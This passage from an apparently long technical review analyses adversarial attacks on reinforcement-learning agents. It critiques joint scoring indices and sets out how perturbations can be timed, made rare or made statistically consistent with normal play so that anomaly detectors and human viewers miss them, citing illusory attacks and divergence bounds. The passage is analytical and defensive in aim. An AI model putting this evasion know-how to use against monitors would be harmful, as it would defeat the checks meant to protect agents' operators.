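| Strategically timed | Carlini–Wagner | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Learned | One step | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Learned | PGD | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
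| Learned | Carlini–Wagner | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Probably idle | None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The idle scores come from a test in which Li, Pan and Cambria moved trained attackers to other games. The attackers trained on Seaquest and Fishing Derby each scored 0.04 on Pong, 0.10 on Boxing and 0.48 on Ms. Pac-Man. Two different attackers would be unlikely to match on all three games unless neither ever attacked. The Pong score also fits this explanation, because the unattacked agent's average already counts as a reward change of 0.07, which gives an index of 0.04 if $s-f$ is set to zero when there are no attacks.

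If this is right, an attacker that does nothing gets almost half of the maximum score on Seaquest or Ms. Pac-Man. An idle score of 0.48 on Seaquest implies a reward change of about 0.96 without an attack. The top of the scale would then be near 30,000 points, while the agent averaged 1,178. An attack could hardly increase the reward change further, so nearly all of the learned attack's gain over the idle attacker, from 0.48 to 0.81, must come from its high success rate and low frequency.

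On Pong, an attack can score well above an idle attacker, so the learned attack's 0.98 is real evidence of damage. Publishing the idle attacker's score next to the others would show this difference. Using the agent's own average as the top of the scale would lower the idle score to about zero, if $s-f$ again counts as zero.

### The disagreement over Carlini–Wagner

With each paper's own timing rule, Carlini–Wagner perturbations scored 0.15 on Pong in *Deep-Attack* and 0.951 in *ATS-O2A*. Both experiments attacked DQN agents.

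The low score surprised Li, Pan and Cambria. They suggested that their attacker couldn't learn a stable timing policy because the perturbations changed the picture so little. Of the three methods they compared, Carlini–Wagner produced the cleanest altered picture but was also the slowest.

Their table makes this explanation doubtful. The evenly spread and strategically timed attacks involve no learning, yet they scored even lower on Pong with Carlini–Wagner perturbations, at 0.04 and 0.07. The score of 0.04 equals the probable idle score, so the perturbations may have had almost no effect on the agent. A test on Seaquest also suggests that the perturbations were the problem. A timing policy trained with Carlini–Wagner scored 0.69 with that method and 0.75 with the one-step method.

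The method can work on Pong. Lin and colleagues used it for their strategically timed attack. Sun and colleagues, who developed the critical point attack, say that it can mislead a network on every input, and they used it in their Pong attack, which needed only two steps. The problem in *Deep-Attack* was therefore probably the settings. If the constant $c$ is too small or the search stops too early, the picture stays nearly clean and the agent's action doesn't change. This could explain both the cleanest picture and the lowest score. *Deep-Attack* lists neither $c$ nor the number of iterations among its settings.

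*Deep-Attack* also describes $Z$, the quantity in the Carlini–Wagner penalty, as a probability. Carlini and Wagner used the scores before the softmax because gradients through the softmax can vanish. If the *Deep-Attack* code used probabilities, its search for adversarial examples may have been weaker.

In *ATS-O2A*, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent scored within 0.006 of each other in four of the five DQN games when both used the ATS-O2A timing and targets. Perhaps both methods nearly always forced the target action, so the score depended on the timing and the choice of target. Evenly spread Carlini–Wagner attacks on the same Pong agent scored only 0.371. The score of 0.951 therefore reflects the whole combination, and the cancellation rule may have raised it by removing failed attempts from the count.

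Neither score credits Carlini–Wagner for keeping the perturbation small, which is what it was designed to do. The success rate, average perturbation size and iteration count for each method would probably settle the disagreement.

### Training an attacker on the index

Li, Pan and Cambria also used their index to train the learned attacker. According to their pseudo-code, the attacker's reward at each step is the index calculated from the totals so far. This gives the attacker some incentives that have little to do with damaging the agent.

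An attacker can protect a good success rate by not attacking again. After one successful attack, its success rate is 100 percent. If the second attack fails, the rate drops to 50 percent and the index falls by 0.25. If the attacker stops after the first success, $s-f$ approaches 1 as the game goes on, and the attacker collects about half of the maximum reward at each step without causing any harm.

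The damage term has a similar problem because it uses the points that the agent has scored so far. Before the first point in Pong, the total is 0 and the reward change is already $(21-0)/42 = 0.5$. In a game where scores start at 0 and only rise, the reward change starts at 1, the maximum, and falls as the agent scores.

The attacker also collects more reward in longer games. With the paper's discount of 0.99, an index of 0.8 at every future step adds up to $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$, while a game that ends now adds nothing further. In Ms. Pac-Man, the attacker might therefore do better by keeping the agent alive without letting it score than by getting it killed. Episode lengths would show whether the trained attackers learned to do this. In Pong, at least, the training produced a damaging attack, since a score of 0.98 with projected gradient descent implies a reward change of about 0.96 or more.

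Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, kept the training reward separate from the index. They attacked simulated cars turning left across oncoming traffic, and gave the attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They chose this over reversing the car's reward because the car earned reward for speed, and the attacker might have learned to slow it down instead. They limited the number of attacks and gave the attacker the number remaining.

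### Multiplying instead of adding

Fan and colleagues then graded each attack by its "attack efficiency",

$$\text{AE} = \text{CR} \times e^{-k\,\text{ANA}},$$

where CR is the collision rate, ANA is the average number of attacks per episode and $k$ is 0.05. Each extra attack lowers the score by about 5 percent, and 14 extra attacks halve it.

Multiplication fixes one flaw of $F$, because an attack that never leads to a collision scores zero however few perturbations it uses. The formula also works when there are no attacks. But it counts collisions that would have happened without the attack. In light traffic, a car trained with PPO crashed in 32 percent of episodes without any attack, so an idle attacker would score 0.32. Attacking at every step with the one-step method raised the collision rate to 70 percent but took 22.66 perturbations on average, which gives about 0.23 by the formula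 (the published table has 0.25). The index therefore ranks doing nothing above an attack that more than doubles the collision rate. Replacing the collision rate with its increase over the unattacked rate would correct this.

The choice of $k$ determines how large the advantage of rare attacks appears. In normal traffic, with the one-step method, the limited attack on the PPO car caused a collision in 96 percent of episodes with an average of 2.51 perturbations, while the every-step attack reached 98 percent with 17.42. The limited attack scores about 106 percent higher at $k = 0.05$, but its lead would be 14 percent at $k = 0.01$ and 335 percent at $k = 0.1$. Fan and colleagues say that $k$ adjusts the weights of the two measures but don't explain why they chose 0.05. They report an average gain of 160 percent over the every-step attack across all their normal-traffic tests, but the gain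 calculated from the scores in their table is about 120 percent.

A value of $k$ chosen for 30-step episodes also doesn't carry over to longer games. If an attack needs 120 perturbations, its score is at most $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, even if it succeeds every time.

### The exchange rate

Any joint index implies how many extra perturbations a given amount of damage is worth. In $F$ with equal weights, one percentage point of attack frequency offsets one percentage point of lost reward. A Pong agent's score can fall by at most 42 points, so each extra point lost offsets perturbing 2.4 percent of the steps, or about 30 perturbations in a 1,250-step game. The critical point attack needed about two perturbations per point. In a game ten times as long, the same lost point would offset about 300 perturbations.

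Li, Pan and Cambria observed a negative correlation between $s-f$ and $d$ for the evenly spread and strategically timed attacks. This follows partly from the formula, because when an attacker lowers its threshold and strikes more often, $f$ rises and $s-f$ usually falls, while the agent loses more reward. The correlation describes what happens when an attacker adjusts the frequency of one attack, so a stealthier attack doesn't necessarily do less damage than a different, less stealthy one. Of the three Pong attacks in the first table, the one with the highest $s-f$ also did the most damage.

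A weighted sum can also miss useful compromises. Suppose three attacks always succeed:

| Attack | Frequency | Reward change | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| B | 20% | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| C | 40% | 0.95 | 0.775 |

Attack B beats A only when $\alpha$ is below 0.40 and beats C only when $\alpha$ is above 0.73, so no choice of weights puts B first. But if an attacker can't risk perturbing more than 25 percent of the steps, B is the most damaging option.

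### When one number helps

A joint index gives a learning algorithm or automated search one number to maximise, and it gives readers a way to sort many results, such as the 90 in the two tables from *ATS-O2A*. Anyone who defines an index must also state how much of one measure they would trade for another, which others can then criticise. The rearranged formula shows that a value of $F$ close to 1 guarantees a good result on all three measures.

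Reward alone can be a worse guide than an imperfect index. In 2026, He and colleagues still ranked attacks in their main Breakout table by the agent's cumulative reward. The DQN agent scored about 356 points without an attack, 34 under the every-step fast gradient sign method and 58 under the strategically timed attack, which they concluded was less effective. When the reward changes are normalised with 0 as the lowest score, they differ by only 0.07. If both attacks had the same success rate, $F$ would favour the timed attack as long as it struck at fewer than about 93 percent of the steps.

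### Curves, caps and undominated attacks

An evaluator can also show the trade-off without choosing weights. Lin and colleagues varied the threshold of their strategically timed attack and plotted the agent's reward against the attack rate. A defender who thinks a detector would notice attacks on 10 percent of steps can read the expected damage at that rate from the plot. Sun and colleagues also tested their SHIFT attack at several frequencies. It reduced the reward substantially even at low frequencies, and more as the frequency rose.

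*Robust Gymnasium* varied one setting at a time in attacks on the actions of a simulated four-legged robot. One test kept the interval between attacks at 50 steps and varied their strength. Another kept the strength constant and compared intervals of 50 and 100 steps. Stronger attacks did more damage, and so did more frequent ones. This design separates the effect of perturbation size from that of frequency, whereas $F$ leaves out size.

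Another option is to cap detectability. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, looked for the most damaging attack that keeps a statistical measure of detectability below a limit. Their attacker changes the agent's actions instead of its observations, but the same approach would work with a cap on frequency. The limit still has to be chosen, but it is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.5.

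Comparing attacks at a single setting can be misleading. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that transfer from one image classifier to another. At a fixed perturbation budget, the attacks with higher success rates also produced more visible changes. But when the researchers varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all of the image-quality measures, because they needed a smaller budget to reach the same success rate. The study didn't include game-playing agents, but comparing timing rules at a single threshold could mislead in the same way.

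Dai and colleagues judge attacks by dominance. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Fan and colleagues' results for the PPO car in normal traffic can be sorted this way:

| Attack | Perturbation | Collision rate | Attacks per episode | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | One step | 46% | 25.77 | Yes |
| Random targets | PGD | 39% | 25.62 | Yes |
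| Every step | One step | 98% | 17.42 | No |
| Every step | PGD | 95% | 18.40 | Yes |
| Limited | One step | 96% | 2.51 | No |
| Limited | PGD | 96% | 2.66 | Yes |

Only two of the six attacks are undominated. The choice between them depends on whether two more collisions per 100 episodes are worth about 15 more perturbations per episode. The collision rates come from 100 episodes, so the difference between 96 and 98 percent could easily be chance, and in another test the limited attack might be the only undominated one.

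Dominance works less well with more measures, because most attacks are then best at something. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey, lists three measures separately: the loss of performance, the share of target actions taken, and the number of consecutive states an attacker must perturb to cause complete failure. The survey describes even these as insufficient and calls for standard benchmarks. Dominance also can't rule out an attack that makes one harmless perturbation in 1,000 steps if every other attack perturbs more often. An evaluator therefore has to set a minimum level of damage before listing the undominated attacks.

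## Whether small or rare perturbations are hard to detect

Researchers call an attack stealthy in three senses. The perturbation can be small, so that each altered picture looks like the original. It can be rare, so that most pictures are unaltered. Or the whole sequence of observations can be statistically consistent with normal play. A perturbation budget limits size and attack frequency measures rarity, but neither accounts for consistency with normal play.

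### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a detector inspects each picture separately and has a 1 percent chance of catching a perturbed one. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one alarm after $n$ perturbed pictures is

$$1 - 0.99^n .$$

Lin and colleagues' timed attack needed to perturb about a quarter of the steps. In a 1,000-step game that is 250 pictures, which would raise an alarm 92 percent of the time. Perturbing only two pictures would raise one 2 percent of the time. If the assumptions hold, this is a strong argument for counting attacks.

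The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the detector also flags one clean picture in 1,000, it raises an alarm in 63 percent of clean 1,000-step games, and a defender can hardly act on an alarm that common. The defender could wait for several alarms in the same game:

| Perturbed pictures in 1,000 | At least one alarm | At least four alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.0% |
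| 250 | 96% | 41% |

Requiring four alarms before flagging a game makes false alarms rare, but the detector then misses most games with 250 perturbed pictures. It still can't distinguish a game with two perturbed pictures from a clean one. Perturbing fewer pictures therefore helps the attacker here too, although the frequent attack is much safer for the attacker than the 92 percent figure suggests.

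A detector's results on different perturbed pictures are probably not independent, because neighbouring pictures look alike and so do the perturbations computed for them. In the extreme case, a detector might recognise every perturbed picture from 1 percent of attacks and none from the rest. It would then catch 1 percent of attacks whether each one perturbed two pictures or 250.

A rare perturbation may also be easier to see. An attacker with only two attempts needs both to work, so they may use a larger perturbation budget. If the detector has a 72 percent chance of catching each of the two perturbed images, the attacker is about as likely to be detected as one who perturbs 250 images with a 1 percent chance of detection each.

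### One impossible picture or a false game

In a 1,000-step game of Pong, an attacker could alter a single frame so that the ball jumps across the court and back, which is an attack frequency of 0.1 percent. Another attacker could reach a frequency of 100 percent by replacing every frame with one from a simulated game, in which the ball obeys the rules and the paddle responds to the agent, but the ball isn't where it is in the real game.

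Which attack is stealthier depends on whether the defender can compare an observation with earlier observations or with the real screen. A defender who checks how far the ball moves between frames will catch the jump at once but never notice the simulated game. A defender who can look at the real screen once, at a random moment, will expose the simulated game almost immediately but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking during the jump.

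Sun and colleagues, who developed the SHIFT attack, call an altered picture "history-aligned" if it could follow from what the agent has already seen, and a sequence "trajectory-faithful" if it stays close to the true pictures. SHIFT-O generates each picture from the true history, so the sequence stays fairly faithful, but a pedestrian, for example, may vanish from one picture to the next. SHIFT-I generates each picture from the false history, which makes the sequence more coherent, but a single true picture could expose it.

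Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of three aims: changing what a picture means, fitting the history and staying close to the truth. Faint noise fits the history and stays close to the truth, at least at small budgets, but it doesn't change what the picture means, because the ball and the pedestrians stay where they were.

### Detectability as a divergence

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent experiences a particular sequence $\tau$ of observations and actions in normal play, and let $P'(\tau)$ be the probability of the same sequence under attack. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure detectability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

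$$D = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, \ln \frac{P(\tau)}{P'(\tau)} .$$

The logarithm shows how strongly a sequence points to normal play rather than an attack, and $D$ is its average over normal games. It is zero only if every sequence is exactly as likely under attack as without one. A detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can then do no better than guess. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack $\varepsilon$-illusory if it does as much damage as possible while keeping $D$ at or below $\varepsilon$, and perfectly illusory if $D$ is zero. (This $\varepsilon$ limits the divergence and is separate from the perturbation budget.)

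The divergence limits what any detector can achieve. If $\alpha$ is the share of clean games that raise a false alarm and $\beta$ is the share of attacked games that the detector misses, then

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D .$$

With a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, a detector can catch 10 percent of attacked games only if $D$ is at least 0.037. The minimum is 0.56 for catching half of them and 2.1 for catching 90 percent. Divergences from independent games add up, so an attack that is hard to detect in one game may become easier to detect over many. At 0.037 per game, the total reaches about 0.56 after 15 games.

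### When attacking less often is easier to detect

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step game. It starts in one of two states, called A and B here, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. The published averages are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action.

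An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state reduces its average reward to 0. But the agent now sees A in two thirds of its games instead of one third, which gives a divergence of $(\ln 2)/3$, or about 0.23. (Franzmeyer and colleagues report about 0.11 in their experiment, which is closer to the 0.10 that base-10 logarithms would give.)

To remain undetectable, the attacker must ensure that the agent still sees A in exactly one third of games. It can do this by always showing B when the state is A, and showing A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$, as usual. It earns a reward only when the state is B and it sees B, which happens in a third of games, so its average reward is $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. Remaining undetectable therefore reduces the damage this attacker can do by only a sixth.

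The example can be extended with an attacker who hides state A but never interferes when the state is B:

| Attack | Games attacked | Games in which the agent sees A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always show the wrong state | All | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only hide A | 1/3 | None | 1/3 |
| Undetectable | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The attacker who only hides A strikes half as often as the undetectable one and does less damage, but is easy to detect because the agent never sees A again. In normal play, the probability of ten games in a row without A is only 1.7 percent. If every forced mistake counted as a success, this attack would still score higher than the undetectable one on the joint index $F$, at 0.67 versus 0.58.

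### Tests with a detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked agents on four simulated control tasks. Three were described earlier: the cart-pole task (CartPole) and the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots. In the fourth, Pendulum, the agent holds a pendulum upright. The agents' observations are short lists of numbers.

Their perfectly illusory attack works like the false game of Pong. The starting positions in these tasks are symmetric, so the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true start, in which a pole leaning left appears to lean right. The attacker then feeds each of the agent's actions into a simulator, which must be accurate, and shows the agent the result. Every observation is false and can be far from the truth, but the sequence follows the normal laws of motion.

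The $\varepsilon$-illusory attack uses reinforcement learning to balance damage against detectability, within a perturbation budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared it with SA-RL (which they call SA-MDP), the learned attack described earlier. SA-RL also has a perturbation budget but no limit on detectability.

The detector learns how observations normally follow one another and gives each new one an anomaly score. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule adds up the scores over time, so many slightly odd observations can together raise an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the detector to raise a false alarm in 3 percent of clean episodes. Each cell below shows the agent's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. SA-RL and the $\varepsilon$-illusory attack both had an L2 budget of 0.2 on normalised observations.

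| Task | No attack | SA-RL | $\varepsilon$-illusory | Perfectly illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

When both attacks had the same budget, the detector flagged nearly every SA-RL episode and almost no $\varepsilon$-illusory ones. The $\varepsilon$-illusory attack still did 66 to nearly 100 percent as much damage as SA-RL. The perfectly illusory attack had more varied effects. It ruined the agent's performance in CartPole but reduced its reward in Hopper by less than a third, perhaps because a mirrored start matters less there.

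Making the perturbations smaller didn't hide them. With a budget of 0.05, the detector still caught SA-RL in 76 to 100 percent of episodes. It also caught MNP, a simpler attack that constrains only the size of the perturbation, in 87 percent of episodes, even though MNP reduced the CartPole score only from 500 to 485.

The test behind these results favoured the illusory attack, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the attack's detectability limit on each task to the sensitivity of the detector they used. A detector unknown to the attacker might do better. During training, they also replaced the exact divergence with a simpler penalty on the squared difference between each observation and the one that normal motion would predict.

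That penalty may have made the observations too regular. On HalfCheetah, the detector raised an alarm in about 3 percent of clean episodes but in none under the $\varepsilon$-illusory attack. Clean play would have produced about 30 alarms over the 1,000 episodes tested, so a defender who watched many episodes could notice that the usual false alarms had stopped.

### Tests with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed videos to ten graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study. The students first watched a video of normal play. They then watched 18 clips of Pendulum (100 frames each) and 24 clips of CartPole (10 frames each), and marked any that seemed to show a different system.

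| Clip | Marked as different |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34% |
| $\varepsilon$-illusory | 32% |
| SA-RL | 81% |
| MNP (CartPole only) | 83% |

The students easily spotted the ordinary attacks but marked illusory clips as attacked about as often as clean ones, with no statistically significant difference between the two. With only ten students, this is weak evidence that the clips are indistinguishable. The CartPole clips were very short, and a false-alarm rate of one in three suggests that the students were often guessing.

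### How long an alarm takes

Russo and Proutiere had already used this kind of divergence in their 2021 work on altered actions. They argued that limiting the size of a change doesn't make it stealthy, because detectability depends on the defender's method and a size limit doesn't account for how the system normally moves from one state to the next. A small change in an action could produce a next state that is almost impossible in normal operation, while a large change might produce an ordinary one.

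Their measure is the information rate $I$, the average divergence per step between the next state under attack and the next state in normal operation. It determines how long a good detector needs. If the defender accepts one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, then for large $\bar T$ the worst-case delay before a real alarm is at least roughly

$$\frac{\ln \bar T}{I} .$$

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the minimum detection delay is about 92 steps at an information rate of 0.1 and about 920 steps at a rate of 0.01. The CUSUM rule reaches this minimum in the long run if the defender knows both distributions exactly.

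Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks in a simulated warehouse, where the agent decides how much stock to order without knowing future demand. One attack limited the size of the change in each order, and the other limited the information rate. At settings where both did similar damage, the defender took roughly three times as long to detect the attack with the limited information rate.

That attack also chose its changes partly at random. Russo and Proutiere proved that the best stealthy attack generally has to be partly random, because a fixed response to each situation leaves a more recognisable pattern. Their proof covers only altered actions, but this is also a problem for attacks on observations that always force the same action in the same situation.

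If an attacker attacks at a random 1 percent of steps, the information rate (the average divergence per step) is at most 1 percent of the divergence at an attacked step. But a single observation that is impossible in normal play is conclusive evidence of an attack, however rare the attacks are.

### Similar pictures and detected pictures

Studies of attacks on Atari agents still mostly measure similarity between pictures. He and colleagues compared several attacks by mean squared error, which averages the squared change over all pixels, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures. The two measures can disagree. In their tests, an attack using a generative network had a high SSIM, and so looked natural, despite a large squared error.

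They also ran two detectors on 1,000 altered observations from each attack. EPS-AD compares a statistical score of the observations with the scores of natural ones. Layer Regression (LR) uses the fact that an attack disturbs some layers of a neural network more than others. AAT, He and colleagues' own attack, computes each perturbation from the earlier observations, actions and perturbations. PIA, an earlier attack, is designed to keep the altered observations statistically close to normal play. The table gives the share of altered Pong observations that each detector caught.

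| Attack | EPS-AD | LR |
|---|---|---|
| One-step method | 83% | 77% |
| Strategically timed | 69% | 68% |
| EDGE (uses Carlini–Wagner) | 63% | 71% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| AdvRL-GAN (generative network) | 43% | 34% |
| PIA | 44% | 41% |
| AAT | 45% | 35% |

He and colleagues conclude that AAT can effectively evade detection. It is harder to detect than the one-step method, but it perturbs every step. At a detection rate of 45 percent, EPS-AD would flag about 450 observations in a 1,000-step game. An attacker who perturbs every step needs a far lower detection rate to stay hidden.

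EPS-AD caught 69 percent of the strategically timed attack's altered observations in Pong, 74 percent in Seaquest and 73 percent in Qbert. These rates also undermine the earlier argument that rare perturbations are hard to detect, which assumed a 1 percent chance of detection per picture. At 69 percent, EPS-AD would catch at least one of two altered observations about 90 percent of the time, if detections are independent.

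He and colleagues don't report how often the detectors flag clean observations, so the absolute detection rates are weak evidence of how useful either detector would be in practice. A detector that flagged 45 percent of all observations at random would also catch 45 percent of AAT's perturbed observations. The differences between attacks are still informative, because each detector presumably used the same settings throughout.

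### Large changes that look normal

SHIFT doesn't limit the norm of its perturbations, so it can move a ball or remove a car, which changes a few pixels by a lot. Sun and colleagues ran two detectors on the attacks from their Freeway comparison, described earlier. Both detectors measure how much brightness has to move to turn one picture into the next. One flags three unusual steps in a row, and the other uses a CUSUM rule. The two detectors agreed on every attack.

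| Attack | Agent's score | SSIM | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 0.9972 | No |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.7461 | Yes |
| MinBest, budget 1/255 | 30.2 | 0.9965 | Yes |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 0.8237 | No |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 0.9990 | No |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 0.9904 | No |

The detectors caught MinBest, which lowers the probability of the agent's best action, but missed the weaker version of projected gradient descent, although the two attacks have the same budget and almost the same SSIM. They also missed the rotated pictures, even though rotation lowered the SSIM much more. This makes sense for detectors that compare neighbouring pictures, because two pictures rotated by the same angle differ about as much as the originals. SSIM, which measures similarity to the true picture, therefore poorly predicts whether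 these detectors will raise an alarm.

SSIM is also a poor indicator of whether a change matters to the agent's play. Moving the ball in Pong alters only a few of the 7,056 pixels, so the average similarity hardly changes, but choosing the right move depends mostly on the ball's position. SHIFT-O had the highest SSIM in the table and did more damage than any attack with a perturbation budget.

Sun and colleagues also measured realism with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal pictures. It rebuilds unusual pictures less accurately. SHIFT's pictures had an average rebuilding error of about 1, compared with at least 3.4 for every other attack. But SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to adjust its pictures while generating them, which partly explains the low error. An independently trained detector would be a fairer test.

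Another test used DIRE, a method for detecting pictures made by diffusion models, the kind of image generator that SHIFT uses. On Pong, it detected 98 percent of ordinary diffusion-made pictures but only 3 percent of SHIFT-O's and 4 percent of SHIFT-I's. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering the generator towards harmful pictures gives those pictures larger reconstruction errors, which DIRE associates with real pictures. They trained the classifier only on clean pictures and ordinary diffusion output, so a defender who knew about the attack could probably do better.

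None of these tests measured how well the detectors catch rare attacks, because SHIFT attacked at every step. The detector that requires three unusual steps in a row would miss a single impossible picture, because one altered picture produces only two unusual comparisons, with the picture before it and the picture after it.

### Detectors built for agents

A detector for an agent can use the agent's recent observations and actions, a history that a detector for an image classifier lacks. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed a detector based on "visual foresight". A model predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and the detector compares the agent's action probabilities for the predicted frame with those for the actual frame. A large difference suggests an attack.

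Because this detector is based on actions, it can ignore noise that doesn't affect the agent's choice and detect a tiny perturbation that turns "up" into "down". It may also catch rare attacks better than frequent ones. An isolated perturbation should stand out because the prediction, made from clean earlier pictures, should be good, whereas frequent attacks may alter the pictures used to make the prediction. A coherent false game would pass the test, because each picture would match the model's prediction. In an unpredictable game, a new enemy could change the best action and set off a false alarm.

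Other detectors use different signs of an attack. As Franzmeyer and colleagues describe it, Tekgul and colleagues' detector checks whether the agent's recent sequence of actions is plausible. Sun and colleagues mention a method by Xiong and colleagues that uses an autoencoder to detect and repair altered observations. They also mention SO-INRD, by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, which examines how sharply the agent's loss curves around an observation. Even if an attacker makes every picture plausible, a detector might still catch the attack from the agent's strange actions or the network's unusual sensitivity.

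A detector helps only if the defender has something safer to do when it raises an alarm, such as stopping the car or handing control to a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues modelled this by not counting the attacker's damage in episodes where the detector raised an alarm. On Pendulum with a budget of 0.05, SA-RL lowered the agent's score by about 608 points per episode, but the detector caught 76 percent of those episodes. If detected and undetected episodes did equal damage, about 144 points per episode would count on average. The $\varepsilon$-illusory attack lowered the score by only 335 points but was never detected, so all 335 would count.

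The alarm also has to come in time. In the earlier TORCS example, the critical point attack struck only three steps before the predicted danger. A CUSUM rule that needs dozens of steps of evidence would be too slow to prevent the crash, so the defender would need a detector that can act on one suspicious observation without stopping the car at every false alarm.

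## Whether the results hold for other agents and for defended ones

A high score for an attack can mean that the attack is strong or that the victim is weak. Most of the scores so far come from attacks on small, undefended networks that play Atari games. Researchers have also attacked agents with memory, agents trained to resist attacks, teams of agents and Go programs, but seldom with the same measures.

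### DQN and actor-critic agents

A3C and A2C are actor-critic algorithms, which train an actor to output action probabilities and a critic to estimate future reward. In both 2017 comparisons, A3C withstood attacks better than DQN overall, but the results differ for Pong. Huang and colleagues saw one of their clearest gaps in that game, while Lin and colleagues found no advantage for A3C. Huang and colleagues tested so few agents per game that differences between individual agents could easily be mistaken for differences between algorithms.

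Li and colleagues suggest that A2C agents are also more robust. The scores in *ATS-O2A* (2023) can be used to test this, because the evenly spread attack ignores the victim's action probabilities when choosing when to attack, while the other two attacks rely on them. The table averages the joint index $F$ over the five games and three perturbation methods.

| Timing | DQN | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.547 | 0.543 |
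| Strategically timed | 0.649 | 0.335 |
| ATS-O2A | 0.803 | 0.606 |

The evenly spread attack scored almost the same on average against A2C agents as against the others, and scored lower against A2C in only 8 of 15 comparisons. If A2C agents were harder to fool, this attack should also have scored lower against them. The gap appears only when the attacker relies on the agent's confidence, which supports the earlier explanation that the thresholds were poorly suited to A2C agents. The index could still hide differences that cancel out, such as a lower success rate offset by a larger loss of reward.

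A newer comparison doesn't show which agent is more robust either. In the moon-landing game used by Mohan and colleagues, the DQN agent kept 79 percent of its normal reward under the one-step method and 85 percent under projected gradient descent, averaged over several budgets. An agent trained with SAC (soft actor-critic) kept 97 and 59 percent. The SAC agent looks more robust under the one-step method, and the DQN agent under projected gradient descent. The budgets also differ, because the DQN attacks had an L-infinity limit and the SAC attacks an L2 limit. With eight input values, an L-infinity limit allows a perturbation up to 2.8 times as large in L2 terms as an L2 limit of the same value.

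The most robust agent in that benchmark may ignore its observations. On the simulated motorway, an agent trained with PPO kept exactly 100 percent of its reward under all three attacks, with no defence and with each of six defences, which is what would happen if it always took the same action. Two of those defences reduced the SAC driver's reward by more than two thirds.

### Moving an attacker to another game

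When Li, Pan and Cambria moved their learned attackers to other games, only the timing of the attacks had to transfer, because a gradient method computed each perturbation on the current victim. The table gives the joint index for each pairing, next to the score an attacker would probably get by never attacking.

| Tested on | Idle | Trained on Pong | Boxing | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Fishing Derby |
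|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Boxing | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Seaquest | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The attacker trained on Pong scored 0.98 against the Pong agent, while the Seaquest attacker scored 0.04 against the same agent with the same perturbation method. The lower score is therefore no evidence that the Pong agent is robust.

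Li, Pan and Cambria see some transfer in the attackers trained on Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, whose scores on other games stay around 0.5. However, an attacker that never strikes does almost as well on Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, and one that ruins the game by striking at every step scores 0.5 on any game. Three pairings give better evidence of transfer, because their scores are too high to be explained by either idling or constant attack: Pong to Fishing Derby (0.64), Ms. Pac-Man to Boxing (0.60) and Ms. Pac-Man to Pong (0.54).

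### Agents with memory

DreamerV3 updates an internal state with each new picture and chooses its action from that state. A toy version shows why this changes the attacker's problem. Suppose the state is a single number that keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step and takes 10 percent from the new observation:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,o_t .$$

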